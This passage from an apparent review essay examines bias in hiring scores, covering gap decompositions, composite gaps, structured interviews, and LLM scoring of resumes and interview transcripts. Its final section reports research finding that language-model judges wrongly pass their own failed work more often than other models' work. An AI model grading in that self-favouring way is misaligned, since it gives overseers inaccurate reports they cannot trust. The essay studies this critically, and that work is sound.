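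In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to separate acceptable from unacceptable parts of a gap statistically. They generated 60,800 resumes for five occupations from US population data, so that race, sex, education, experience, names and home states are related roughly as they are in reality. They then estimated how much of the effect of race or sex on a model's score passes through education and experience, and how much through names and home states. Across eight models, they found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps did not reveal. An overall gap can miss discrimination when opposite effects cancel out. For example, if one group gains 0.2 points through its qualifications and loses 0.2 through its names, the overall gap is zero.

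The result of such an analysis depends on which features count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues describe their division as one of several plausible choices, and Barach's census experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Barach treated education, weekly hours and type of employer as merit. Women's impact ratio started at 0.08, and correcting every decision that sex, race or age group had changed raised it only to 0.45. Barach attributes the remaining shortfall to merit features that act as proxies. But men and women in the data may also have differed in education and hours for reasons that matter to the outcome. The calculation is the same under either interpretation, so somebody has to decide for each job whether weekly hours are fair to reward.

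Because the combination rule is explicit, the employer in the invented example can calculate the effect of each repair before making it:

| Repair | Gap in the total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Move 0.1 of the weight from communication to skills | 0.32 |
| Drop culture fit | 0.31 |
| Remove the effect of names on communication | 0.28 |
| Drop culture fit and remove the effect of names on communication | 0.18 |

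These are predictions. A rewritten question might not work as the employer intended, so the employer still has to run the system again.

### How small gaps add up

The gaps so far have been in points. To compare scores with different spreads, researchers use the standardised gap, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Standardised gaps do not simply average. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give a formula by Sackett and Ellingson for the standardised gap D in the sum of k equally weighted scores, each with the same spread:

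D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r).

Each d is the standardised gap in one score, and r is the average correlation between the scores. With four criteria, a gap of 0.30 on each and a correlation of 0.2,

D = 1.2 / √(4 + 12 × 0.2) = 1.2 / 2.53 ≈ 0.47.

The composite gap is more than 50% larger than the gap on any single criterion. Adding the four scores together increases the difference between the group averages fourfold, from 0.3 to 1.2, but increases the spread within each group only from 1 to 2.53. The spread grows less because an applicant who does well on one criterion often does worse on another, so high and low scores partly cancel. If the four scores always rose and fell together (r = 1), the composite gap would stay at 0.30.

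With the same gap and correlation, the composite gap grows with the number of criteria, from 0.39 for two to 0.57 for ten and 0.61 for twenty, and it approaches 0.67 as more are added. An employer that replaces one question with twenty can therefore end up with a larger standardised gap even though no single question has become more biased. The larger gap may reflect a real difference in ability, which twenty questions measure with less random error than one. But it can also arise if the model marks women down slightly on every question for no good reason, because those small penalties accumulate in the same way.

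The formula also explains why adding a criterion on which the groups are equal helps less than people expect. Many of the researchers' colleagues guessed that combining a score that has a gap of 1.0 with one that has none would halve the gap to 0.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the gap is 0.71. Adding a second, third and fourth uncorrelated gap-free score lowers it to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. Combining two uncorrelated scores with gaps of 0.6 and 0.4 also gives 0.71, which is larger than either. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) reports calculations for many such combinations. Adding low-gap measures to a high-gap ability test made the gap substantially smaller, but most of the combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

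### What a cutoff does to a gap

The impact ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff as well as on the gap. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the lower-scoring group's impact ratio is as follows:

| Share of the higher-scoring group that passes | Ratio for a gap of 0.30 | Ratio for a gap of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
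| 10% | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The ratio is lowest when few people pass, because the two groups' bell curves differ most, in relative terms, at the top. An employer that interviews most applicants can have a sizeable gap and still satisfy the four-fifths rule, while one that interviews few fails it badly with the same scoring system. Gaps that each satisfy the rule can also combine to break it. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, a criterion with a gap of 0.20 gives a ratio of 0.84. Four such criteria with correlations of 0.2 have a composite gap of 0.32, which lowers the ratio to 0.75.

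Cutoffs also limit what an auditor can learn by dividing a gap among separate scores. Suppose the totals in the invented example have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group and 10% of the men pass. With the original gap of 0.40, the women's impact ratio is 0.46. Removing the effect of names on communication raises it to 0.59, and removing the effect on culture fit as well raises it to 0.75. Each correction reduces the gap by 0.12 points, but the first adds 0.13 to the ratio and the second adds 0.16, and whichever correction comes second would add more. An auditor can therefore calculate how much of the gap in average totals comes from communication, but cannot assign it a single share of the shortfall in the impact ratio.

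In practice, an auditor who has every applicant's sub-scores on file can replace the faulty answers, reapply the rule and count who would have passed, without using the bell curve. In a small pool, though, chance alone can change the ratio a lot.

### Choosing the weights

Repairing a biased answer should make a system both fairer and more accurate, because the points that women lose for their names have nothing to do with how well they communicate. Changing the weights, however, can reduce adverse impact but make predictions worse. The *Oversampling* paper points out that some of the best predictors of job performance, such as multiple-choice tests of cognitive ability, have large gaps between groups, while methods with smaller gaps, such as personality tests, tend to predict less well.

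De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, calculated how much accuracy an employer would have to give up. Their example concerns an employer that hires 15% of its applicants, of whom three quarters are White and one quarter Black. It has four scores for each of them, from a cognitive test, a structured interview (in which every candidate answers the same questions), a measure of conscientiousness and a questionnaire about the applicant's background. The gaps, validities and correlations came mainly from reviews of earlier studies. For each impact ratio, the researchers looked for the weights that give the best predicted job performance among the people hired:

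| Predicted performance of those hired | Impact ratio | Cognitive test | Interview | Conscientiousness | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Performance is in standard deviations, and the top row has the weights that predict it best. Accepting 5% less performance raises the impact ratio from 0.30 to 0.48 and the number of Black applicants hired by about half. The early gains require little loss of performance because the cognitive test has by far the largest gap (1.0, compared with 0.33 or less for the others), and the other scores can replace much of its predictive value. Later gains require larger losses, and reaching an impact ratio of four-fifths means giving up about 40% of the predicted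 performance.

Every row of the table is Pareto optimal, meaning no other weights would improve one of the two outcomes without worsening the other. Most weights an employer might choose are not Pareto optimal. At an impact ratio of 0.48, predicted performance could be anywhere between 0.52 and 0.74 depending on the weights. An employer with badly chosen weights can therefore improve both outcomes at once, and an auditor who knows the weights can check whether this is possible. This requires separate scores, because a single overall score has no weights to adjust.

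The calculation does not determine which row to choose. De Corte and colleagues call it a value judgement whether a loss of 1%, 5% or 10% is small enough to accept. Potosky, Bobko and Roth were more sceptical in *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, writing that organisations using the method give up some validity in the hope of reducing adverse impact. They are right that the loss of validity and the reduction in adverse impact are both estimates. An employer using language models would also need new estimates, because a model's sub-score for "communication" may not have the same validity or the same gap as a structured interview. The employer would have to follow up the people it hired, since weights learned from past hiring decisions can reproduce the bias in those decisions.

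The number of scores also matters. Rottman et al. (2023) note in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* that earlier methods of this kind typically used only a few variables per applicant, whereas software can now extract far more from resumes and other sources. More variables give an employer more ways to reduce a gap with little loss of validity, but they also make it harder to defend each weight as a judgement about the job.

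Employers should fix faulty questions before they adjust any weights. In the invented example, moving half of communication's weight to skills reduces the gap to 0.32. But women still lose 0.18 points because of their names (0.06 through communication and 0.12 through culture fit), and good communicators of both sexes get less credit.

### When the parts do not add up

The identity does not hold when a question has a minimum score, because high scores on other questions cannot make up for failing it. Suppose the employer rejects everyone who scores below 5 on communication, and 90% of men and 75% of women reach 5. The average communication gap and its weight of 0.2 no longer show how much the question matters. The auditor can instead multiply the impact ratios of the two steps. At the minimum, the women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83. If the ratio among the remaining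 applicants is 0.90, the overall impact ratio is 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.75. This is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, although the ratio at each step is above it.

The order of hiring stages also affects the impact ratio. Sackett and colleagues calculated the results of a two-stage process, with half of the applicants passing each stage. Using the cognitive test and background questionnaire first, then the interview and conscientiousness scores, gave an impact ratio of 0.45. The reverse order gave 0.39, with almost the same predicted performance. They quote an earlier warning that no simple rule determines which order is better, so an employer has to calculate the effect for its own scores and applicants.

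A scoring rule can also create a gap by rewarding a combination of criteria, even when neither criterion has a gap on its own. Suppose half of the men and half of the women know payroll software, and half of each group has managed a team, but 40% of men and 20% of women meet both criteria. If the rule adds 2 points for meeting both, men gain an average of 0.4 points more than women. If the employer treats the combination as a separate question, with a weight of 2 and a gap of 0.2, the weighted gaps again add up to the gap in total scores.

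The weights themselves may differ between groups when a model chooses the total. The contribution of one question is then

average weight × gap in answers + gap in weights × average answer.

If men and women both average 6 on experience, but the model gives it a weight of 0.30 for men and 0.25 for women, men gain 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points over women even though their experience scores are the same. Economists call separating differences in scores from differences in weights a Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, differences in weights offset a small penalty. An Arabic man's name lowered the score by 0.026 points when everything else matched the project, although its average effect was close to zero. A stated rule prevents this problem in the total by giving everyone the same weights. The model could still apply a stricter standard to one group when it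 answers a question, but that would appear as a gap in the sub-score.

If a model's score is not a weighted sum, an itemised explanation can leave out much of the effect. Barach describes a woman with a score of 28.1 who would have scored 66.3 with the favoured sex, race and age group, a difference of 38 points. In the itemised explanation, sex accounts for 9.8 points, age for 7.2 and race for 4.5, a total of only 21.5. The 38 points came from rescoring her with the real model and the itemised figures from a linear approximation of it, which is probably why they disagree.

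When a language model supplies both the sub-scores and the total, an auditor first has to check whether the total follows from the sub-scores. Regressing the total on the sub-scores is a quick test, and *Autorubric* (2026) gives an example from the grading of students' work. For three of four questions, the graders' answers on the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks, and the regression recovered weights close to the one or two points that each criterion was worth. For the remaining question, they explained only 54%. Thirteen students had full marks although the graders had ticked no criteria, because the graders had judged those answers as a whole.

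A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, since a model could decide on the total and then choose sub-scores to match. With a poor fit, the auditor can write the total as the weighted sum plus a remainder. The gap is then

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + (gap in the remainder).

If women's totals are on average 0.2 points lower than their sub-scores imply, no question accounts for those 0.2 points, so rewriting the questions will not remove them. The employer can remove them by discarding the model's total and calculating one from the sub-scores.

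## Did breaking judgements into parts reduce bias among human assessors?

Employers divided their judgements of people into parts long before language models could read a resume. The best-studied method is the structured interview. Someone first analyses the job to decide which questions matter. Every candidate then answers the same questions, and the interviewer rates each answer separately on an anchored scale, which describes in words what a poor, average and good answer looks like. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression.

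Interviews described as structured vary widely. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, checked 104 interviews described in research against a list of fifteen features of structure and found that a typical one had about six. In 71% of them, interviewers rated each answer or used several scales, but only 11% combined the ratings by formula. Most therefore produced sub-scores without a rule for combining them.

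### Gaps between groups

Levashina and colleagues report a 1998 meta-analysis in which Huffcutt and Roth combined the results of 31 studies. On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received lower interview ratings than White applicants. The gap was 0.32 standard deviations in interviews with little structure and 0.23 in highly structured ones. If scores follow bell curves and half of the White applicants pass, these gaps give impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.82, so only the smaller gap satisfies the four-fifths rule. If only 10% of White applicants pass, the ratios are 0.55 and 0.65, and both fail. The meta-analysis compared interviews at different employers for different jobs, so structure may not account for the whole reduction.

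In their own meta-analysis of structured interviews, Levashina and colleagues found that women and minority applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations lower in eleven studies from before 1996, but 0.02 higher in ten later ones. The later interviews did not have significantly more features of structure, but the earlier interviewers had more often given their ratings at the end of the interview instead of after each answer. This might explain the change, because an interviewer who waits has formed an overall impression by then. However, the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and much else about hiring changed over the same period. Seven of the ten later studies also used mock interviews, with 730 participants between them.

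In a later field study, *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*, McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010) analysed interviews with 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency. Two trained interviewers, assigned at random, questioned each applicant for about an hour. Each interviewer gave 20 ratings from 1 to 7, on qualities such as leadership, integrity and planning, and the ratings within each part of the interview counted equally. Women scored 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations higher than men, and the statistical model showed no significant differences between racial groups. In one part of the interview, the interviewers rated the answers only at the end, and the results were much the same. This is evidence against the idea that rating each answer immediately is what removes the gap.

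The study is limited as evidence for structure because the agency held no unstructured interviews to compare the results with. The result for race also depends on the model, which allows for differences between individual applicants and between individual interviewers. In the unadjusted averages, Black applicants scored 5.39 on the questions about experience and White applicants scored 5.14, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. As in any comparison of real applicants, the groups could also have similar averages despite unequal treatment if they were not equally qualified.

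Experiments with invented candidates avoid that last problem. Levashina and colleagues describe one by Kutcher and Bragger (2004) on bias against overweight applicants. The bias shrank when the researchers standardised only the questions, and disappeared when they also standardised the scoring. This experiment comes closer to directly testing separate, defined ratings than any of the field studies, although it covers one kind of bias in a simulated setting.

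Structure also reduces how much candidates can raise their ratings by charming the interviewer, but it doesn't eliminate the effect. In another meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues report, the correlation between interview ratings and verbal tactics, such as self-promotion and flattery, fell from 0.27 in interviews with little structure to 0.17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics, such as smiling, it fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

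### Favouring similar candidates

Interviewers might also favour people of their own race or gender. McCarthy and colleagues expected structure to counteract this by giving interviewers more job-related information about each candidate and making them use it. Interviewers must keep asking questions until they have covered every topic, take notes, and be ready to explain their ratings to a colleague. The researchers acknowledge that a candidate's race or gender can still influence a judgement at any stage, particularly when an answer is ambiguous.

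They list five earlier studies of race in interviews with most of the features of structure. The results conflict:

| Candidates | Number | Effect of sharing an interviewer's race |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for a custodial job (1992) | 2,805 | Small |
| Police officers seeking promotion (1996) | 153 | Medium |
| Students applying to a manufacturer (2003) | 12,203 | None |
| Applicants to a police force (2004) | 1,334 | None alone, small in combination with the make-up of the panel |
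| Police officers on videotape (2007) | 73 | Small |

The only effect above "small" comes from a study of 153 people, where chance could have had a large influence. McCarthy and colleagues found no significant effect among their own 19,931 applicants. Here too, the unadjusted averages are less reassuring. On the experience questions, Black interviewers gave Black applicants an average of 5.57, which is 0.26 points higher than the 5.31 White interviewers gave them. Both groups gave White applicants 5.14. The model's estimate of the same effect was only 0.04 points. The other two parts of the interview show a similar discrepancy, so the paper's description of its findings as "unequivocal" is too strong.

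Nine of the ten earlier studies listed found no significant effect of gender similarity. At least two of those nine used unstructured interviews, and several others did not specify the type, so the lack of an effect can't be attributed to structured interviewing.

### Formula against overall impression

Once assessors have separate scores, they can combine them by formula or weigh them up in their heads. Psychologists have compared the two methods since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

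The difference was larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted how the same kinds of applicants would do. The formula never had information that was unavailable to the experts, who in many cases knew more. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

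| Outcome | Formula | Experts' overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group of people usually predict less well for another group. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest correction for this, the formula lost its advantage over the experts for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict any of the five better than the formula.

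The main reason is that experts are inconsistent. They may give work history a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next because they believe, usually wrongly, that the second case is special. In earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues describe, a formula that used an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did. An employer with too few past hires to calculate weights can therefore ask several experts to agree on them beforehand and then apply them to every candidate. But practitioners seldom use formulas, despite robust evidence that they do at least as well as overall judgement (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020).

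All of these comparisons measure accuracy, and a more accurate formula can produce a less equal outcome, as in the example that De Corte and colleagues calculated. Kuncel and colleagues also measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, a formula that predicts their ratings well will underrate women too. The studies don't test narrow questions, since both methods started from the same test scores, interviews and records. They support using a formula to combine separate scores once an employer has them.

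### Changing the criteria to suit the candidate

When assessors weigh criteria inconsistently, they can discriminate as well as make mistakes. Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants evaluated a male or female applicant for police chief who was either well educated or streetwise. They changed their view of what the job required, rating education as more important when a man had it than when a woman did, although they did not think the man had better credentials than a woman with the same record.

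An invented example shows why this is hard to notice. An assessor compares a man and a woman for the job on two occasions, and each time gives more weight to whatever the man is good at:

| Applicant | Education | Street experience | Weights used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated man | 8 | 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Streetwise woman | 4 | 8 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Streetwise man | 4 | 8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 6.4 |
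| Educated woman | 8 | 4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 |

The man wins both times. Either set of weights is reasonable for the job, so neither decision looks unfair by itself. The bias doesn't show in the sub-scores either, because men and women both average 6 on each criterion. If the assessor had to use weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both times, the better-educated applicant would win each time, whether a man or a woman.

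When Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is the most direct experimental support for fixing a combination rule in advance to protect against bias, and not only to improve accuracy.

The finding comes from volunteers who judged invented applicants, and managers filling a real job may behave differently. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues revisited research on how people rationalise gender discrimination in hiring, with a large sample and predictions registered in advance. Uhlmann was on this team too, so they describe the replication as only semi-independent. They designed it to compare four explanations of how people choose between male and female candidates: motivation to discriminate, seeing what they expect to see, liberal political motives, and "study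 savviness", where participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may hide a preference for men or even favour women. Because several motives could produce or mask the effect, the 2005 experiments are better evidence that assessors can shift their criteria than of how often they do so in real hiring.

Committing to criteria in advance doesn't prevent other forms of bias. An employer can choose criteria that favour one group, as Duke Power did with its diploma requirement. An assessor who can't change the weights can still score a favoured candidate's answers more generously, although anchored scales make that harder to justify.

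### Rating the parts before forming an overall view

An assessor who has already decided to hire someone may adjust every later rating to fit that decision, which is one way halo arises among human graders. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this. Malin, who wrote a master's thesis on how organisations evaluate charities, summarises its principles as splitting the judgement into parts, assessing each part independently and delaying the overall judgement.

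Under this procedure, the employer considering Nadia Brandt's application would first list the qualities the payroll job requires. Different people would then rate her software skills, tax knowledge and management experience without seeing each other's ratings. If only one person were available, that person would rate the qualities one at a time. Nobody would discuss whether to hire her until all the ratings were in. The panel members would then look at the ratings together and write down their own verdicts before anyone spoke. After discussing them, each member would give a second verdict, and the panel would average these or put the decision to a vote.

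Most of the evidence for the procedure concerns its separate parts. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, and averaging independent estimates usually reduces error. Malin also cites research in which forensic experts reached inconsistent conclusions about the same fingerprints, especially after receiving potentially biasing information about the case. An early example of the combination is an interview Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated six traits one by one and only then gave an overall impression. By his account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance better than the army's previous overall evaluations had, and the delayed impression did just as well as the sum. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether the procedure treats groups more equally.

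The delayed impression is meant partly to make the procedure acceptable to people who dislike leaving a decision to a formula. But it also lets the panel overrule the sub-scores. An auditor therefore has to compare the panel's verdicts with the weighted totals, as they would for a model that chooses its own total.

Keeping the ratings independent is also difficult in practice. None of the charity evaluators in Malin's survey did it. Those she interviewed said that it differed too much from their usual process and that they lacked the staff.

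### Whole applicants or one attribute each

An employer with several assessors can give each one a share of the applicants, or a single attribute to score for many applicants. In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements, assuming a fixed formula combines the scores in both.

Assessors who see more applicants have a better idea of what counts as a good one. Wang and colleagues asked 200 online workers to judge which fifth of a pool of 1,000 applicants each score belonged to, without telling them how the scores were distributed. Workers who saw 5 scores were wrong by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 were wrong by 0.84. The second group's error fell from 0.95 on the first five scores to 0.74 on the last five. Scoring a single attribute lets an assessor get through more applicants in the same time, so it should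 reduce this kind of error. However, the workers were judging plain numbers, and real applications are harder to compare.

Having each assessor judge whole applicants saves effort, because an assessor who sees that an applicant is weak on one attribute can skip the other attributes. In simulations with 200 applicants and two attributes, skipping did little harm when the attributes were closely related, because applicants who were weak on one were usually weak on the other. When the attributes were unrelated, skipping often meant missing the best applicant.

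Neither arrangement is always better at limiting bias. Suppose two assessors score applicants on two attributes, every applicant deserves 8 on both, and one assessor halves all the scores of women. If each assessor takes half of the applicants, half of the women average 4 and the other half average 8. If each assessor takes one attribute, every woman gets a 4 and an 8, for an average of 6. Women lose 2 points on average either way, but the effect on who passes depends on the cutoff:

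| Arrangement | Women who pass a cutoff of 5 | Women who pass a cutoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole applicants | 50% | 50% |
| One attribute each | 100% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues analysed a similar case mathematically. Two assessors try to find the single best applicant using two attributes, and each applicant is equally good on both. Half the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. If bias can affect only one attribute, assigning one attribute to each assessor is never worse. If bias can affect both, and a biased assessor gives everyone in the disadvantaged group a zero, the better method depends on how widely applicants differ. When attributes are assigned and one assessor is biased, every disadvantaged applicant loses half of her total. If the best applicant is disadvantaged, she can then win only if she is more than twice as good as her strongest competitor from the other group.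 Assigning attributes is better only if the chance of that is above one in four. These results come from theory and simulation, and the researchers did not test them on real assessors.

How the assessors divide the work also affects whether an auditor can trace a gap in scores to its source. If each assessor scores one attribute, the biased assessor in the example creates a 4-point gap on one question and none on the other. That gap is easy to see, but the auditor can't tell whether the question or the assessor caused it until someone else scores the same answers. If each assessor scores whole applicants, there is a 2-point gap on both questions. If the employer assigned applicants at random, the auditor can compare the two assessors and find that the whole gap comes from one of them. An employer that uses the same language model for every question has only one assessor, so it can't make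 this comparison, and it has no scores from an unbiased assessor to reduce the gap.

Assigning attributes separately might also reduce bias because an assessor who sees only a research statement, without the applicant's name or the rest of the file, has less information that could trigger it. Wang and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it.

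## Where does bias appear when language models score one criterion at a time?

Most of the hiring experiments described so far measured gaps in an overall score. Wen and colleagues also report gaps for some of their five scored dimensions. These gaps are a first indication of which questions are most open to bias.

### Five scores for each resume

Wen and colleagues took real resumes from ten occupations, with ten job descriptions for each. Five models scored every resume from 1 to 5 on relevance to the role, significance of the experience, relevance of the skills, achievements, and cultural fit. The models also scored versions the researchers made for five racial groups. The researchers changed only the name in one test and an activity in the other, so that someone who had supported "students in STEM fields" now supported Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American or White students.

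For three of the five dimensions, they give each model's largest gap between the original resumes and any group's versions:

| Model | Cultural fit | Significance of experience | Relevance of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.80 (Asian) | +0.60 (Asian) | +0.40 (Asian) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.50 (Asian) | −0.40 (Asian) | −0.30 (Black) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.20 (Asian) | −0.18 (Asian) | −0.10 (Black) |
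| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.20 (Hispanic) | +0.14 (Black) | +0.10 (White) |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.10 (Hispanic) | −0.04 (Asian) | −0.05 (Native American) |

Cultural fit has the largest gap in all five models, usually about twice the gap in skills. But only GPT-4o and Llama have large gaps, and those gaps go in opposite directions. The other three models' scores differ from the original by at most 0.20 points on each of these dimensions.

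The table also makes the dimensions look more comparable than they are. Each cell shows whichever group had the largest gap, so reading across a row can mean comparing Asian resumes with Black ones. Picking the largest of five gaps exaggerates the result for any dimension with erratic scores. Cultural fit scores may well be erratic, because the question leaves so much to the model's judgement. The researchers give no margins of error for individual dimensions.

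GPT-4o's preference for Asian resumes came almost entirely from the activities. Averaged over the ten occupations, the Asian activities raised the overall score by 0.37 points. The Asian names raised it by only 0.04, less than any other group's names did. It is unclear how much of the 0.37 is racial bias. Helping Asian students is no better a qualification than helping students in general, so the increase has no obvious justification. But a programme for White students would strike most readers as much stranger than one for Asian students, so the versions differ in more than the race they suggest.

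The gap identity offers a rough check on these figures. If the overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions, a gain of 0.37 means the five separate gains must add up to 1.85. The three in the table add up to 1.80, so relevance to the role and achievements would have contributed almost nothing. But the paper's summary table puts the average gain at 0.29, which would mean the combined score for those two dimensions fell. In the test of men's and women's names, the scores for GPT-4o-mini are also identical to those for GPT-4o in all ten occupations, which is probably a copying error. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact size of the gaps.

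The researchers also had the models rank sets of five resumes, one for each racial group, with 1 as the best rank. The rankings look quite different from the scores. GPT-4o gave Asian and White resumes the same average rank, 2.8. GPT-4o-mini's scores had barely differed between the groups, but it gave Black resumes an average rank of 1.7 and Native American resumes 4.3. The ranking prompt labelled every resume with a race, and the five resumes came from different people, so these results don't show that ranking reveals bias that scoring misses.

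All five models date from 2024, and several of the dimensions are close to broad judgements. The models gave all five scores at once, so GPT-4o's gap of 0.40 on skills could come from how it judged skills, or from favourable scoring on one dimension carrying over to the others.

### Interview transcripts from Britain and India

An interview gives a model more of the candidate's own language than a resume does. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, who recorded answers to five common interview questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical problems with some recordings left 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated from 1 to 5 on statements grouped under four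 traits.

GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts lower scores on all four traits:

| Trait | Example of a statement | Indian median | British median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | The candidate would make an effective employee | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Positive impression | The candidate gave a good impression | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Self-promotion | The candidate makes people aware of their accomplishments | 2.50 | 2.75 |
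| Storytelling | The candidate told a clear and concise story | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Gemini also rated the Indian transcripts lower on hireability, positive impression and storytelling, but not significantly lower on self-promotion or any of the four statements under it. Even GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant difference in whether candidates talked proudly about their experience or education. The gaps were therefore smaller when the models rated what candidates said about themselves than when they rated how good the candidates were.

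The storytelling criterion doesn't fit that pattern. It had the largest gap in GPT-4o's scores, although it consists of a single statement about a fairly specific property. Even a narrow question like this can require a judgement of style.

To find out whether style explained the gaps, Rao and colleagues ran a regression on vocabulary, sentence length, reading ease, and the use of hedging and assertive words. Hedging and assertiveness made no significant difference. Longer sentences and easier language both went with lower scores, which the researchers interpret as a preference for dense but concise speech. But the measure of reading ease they used, the Flesch formula, already counts sentence length:

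reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

For hireability, each extra word per sentence directly lowers the score by 0.014 points. It also lowers reading ease by about one point, which raises the score by 0.016. These two effects cancel almost exactly, as they do for the other three traits. The remaining association is with word length, and an extra tenth of a syllable per word goes with a hireability score about 0.14 points higher. If that association is causal, the models gave higher scores for long words, even though few jobs require them.

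Style did not account for the gaps. British transcripts still scored higher than Indian ones with the same values on all these measures, by 0.44 points on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling.

The remaining gaps could reflect bias, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The British participants spoke English as their first language, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. No human recruiter rated the transcripts, so there is no way to tell whether the groups performed differently or the scoring errors differed between them.

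The researchers also tested names directly by giving each of 50 Indian transcripts eight names, covering every combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by region or caste. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, but these were no longer significant in follow-up comparisons. Because all the names were Indian, this test does not show whether a British name would have raised an Indian candidate's score.

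### Yes/no questions with checkable answers

Research on the grading of AI outputs shows that an employer can't safely rule out bias by asking only yes/no questions about facts, because at least one kind of bias, self-preference, can still affect the answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge their own and one another's work against criteria that software can check. Some criteria came from instructions such as "no commas", and others from coding problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a certain test. Since the researchers knew the right answers, they could count how often a judge passed work that had failed. A judge's self-preference ratio is 1, meaning no self-preference, if it wrongly passes its own failures at the same rate as those of unrelated models. If it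 wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of theirs, the ratio is 1.5.

On the instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were significantly higher. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, though its margin of error ran from 0.48 to 2.53. On the coding tests, eight models had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, and GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The researchers' headline figure, that judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the work is their own, therefore doesn't describe either set of results well.

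The ratio of twenty is also less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly and so made few mistakes. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program may also misunderstand it while checking the program, which is a blind spot more than favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing work that was equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed high for all but the easiest work. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve judges, which doesn't capture a mistake that only one of them tends to make. Resumes rarely contain problems that a model could misunderstand in this way. Checking whether a resume lists a licence is more like checking for commas, where self-preference was small.

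Self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it judged an answer against criteria. But using criteria did no better at reducing self-preference than asking for a single score for the whole answer, and asking about one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow scope makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. Combining the verdicts of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

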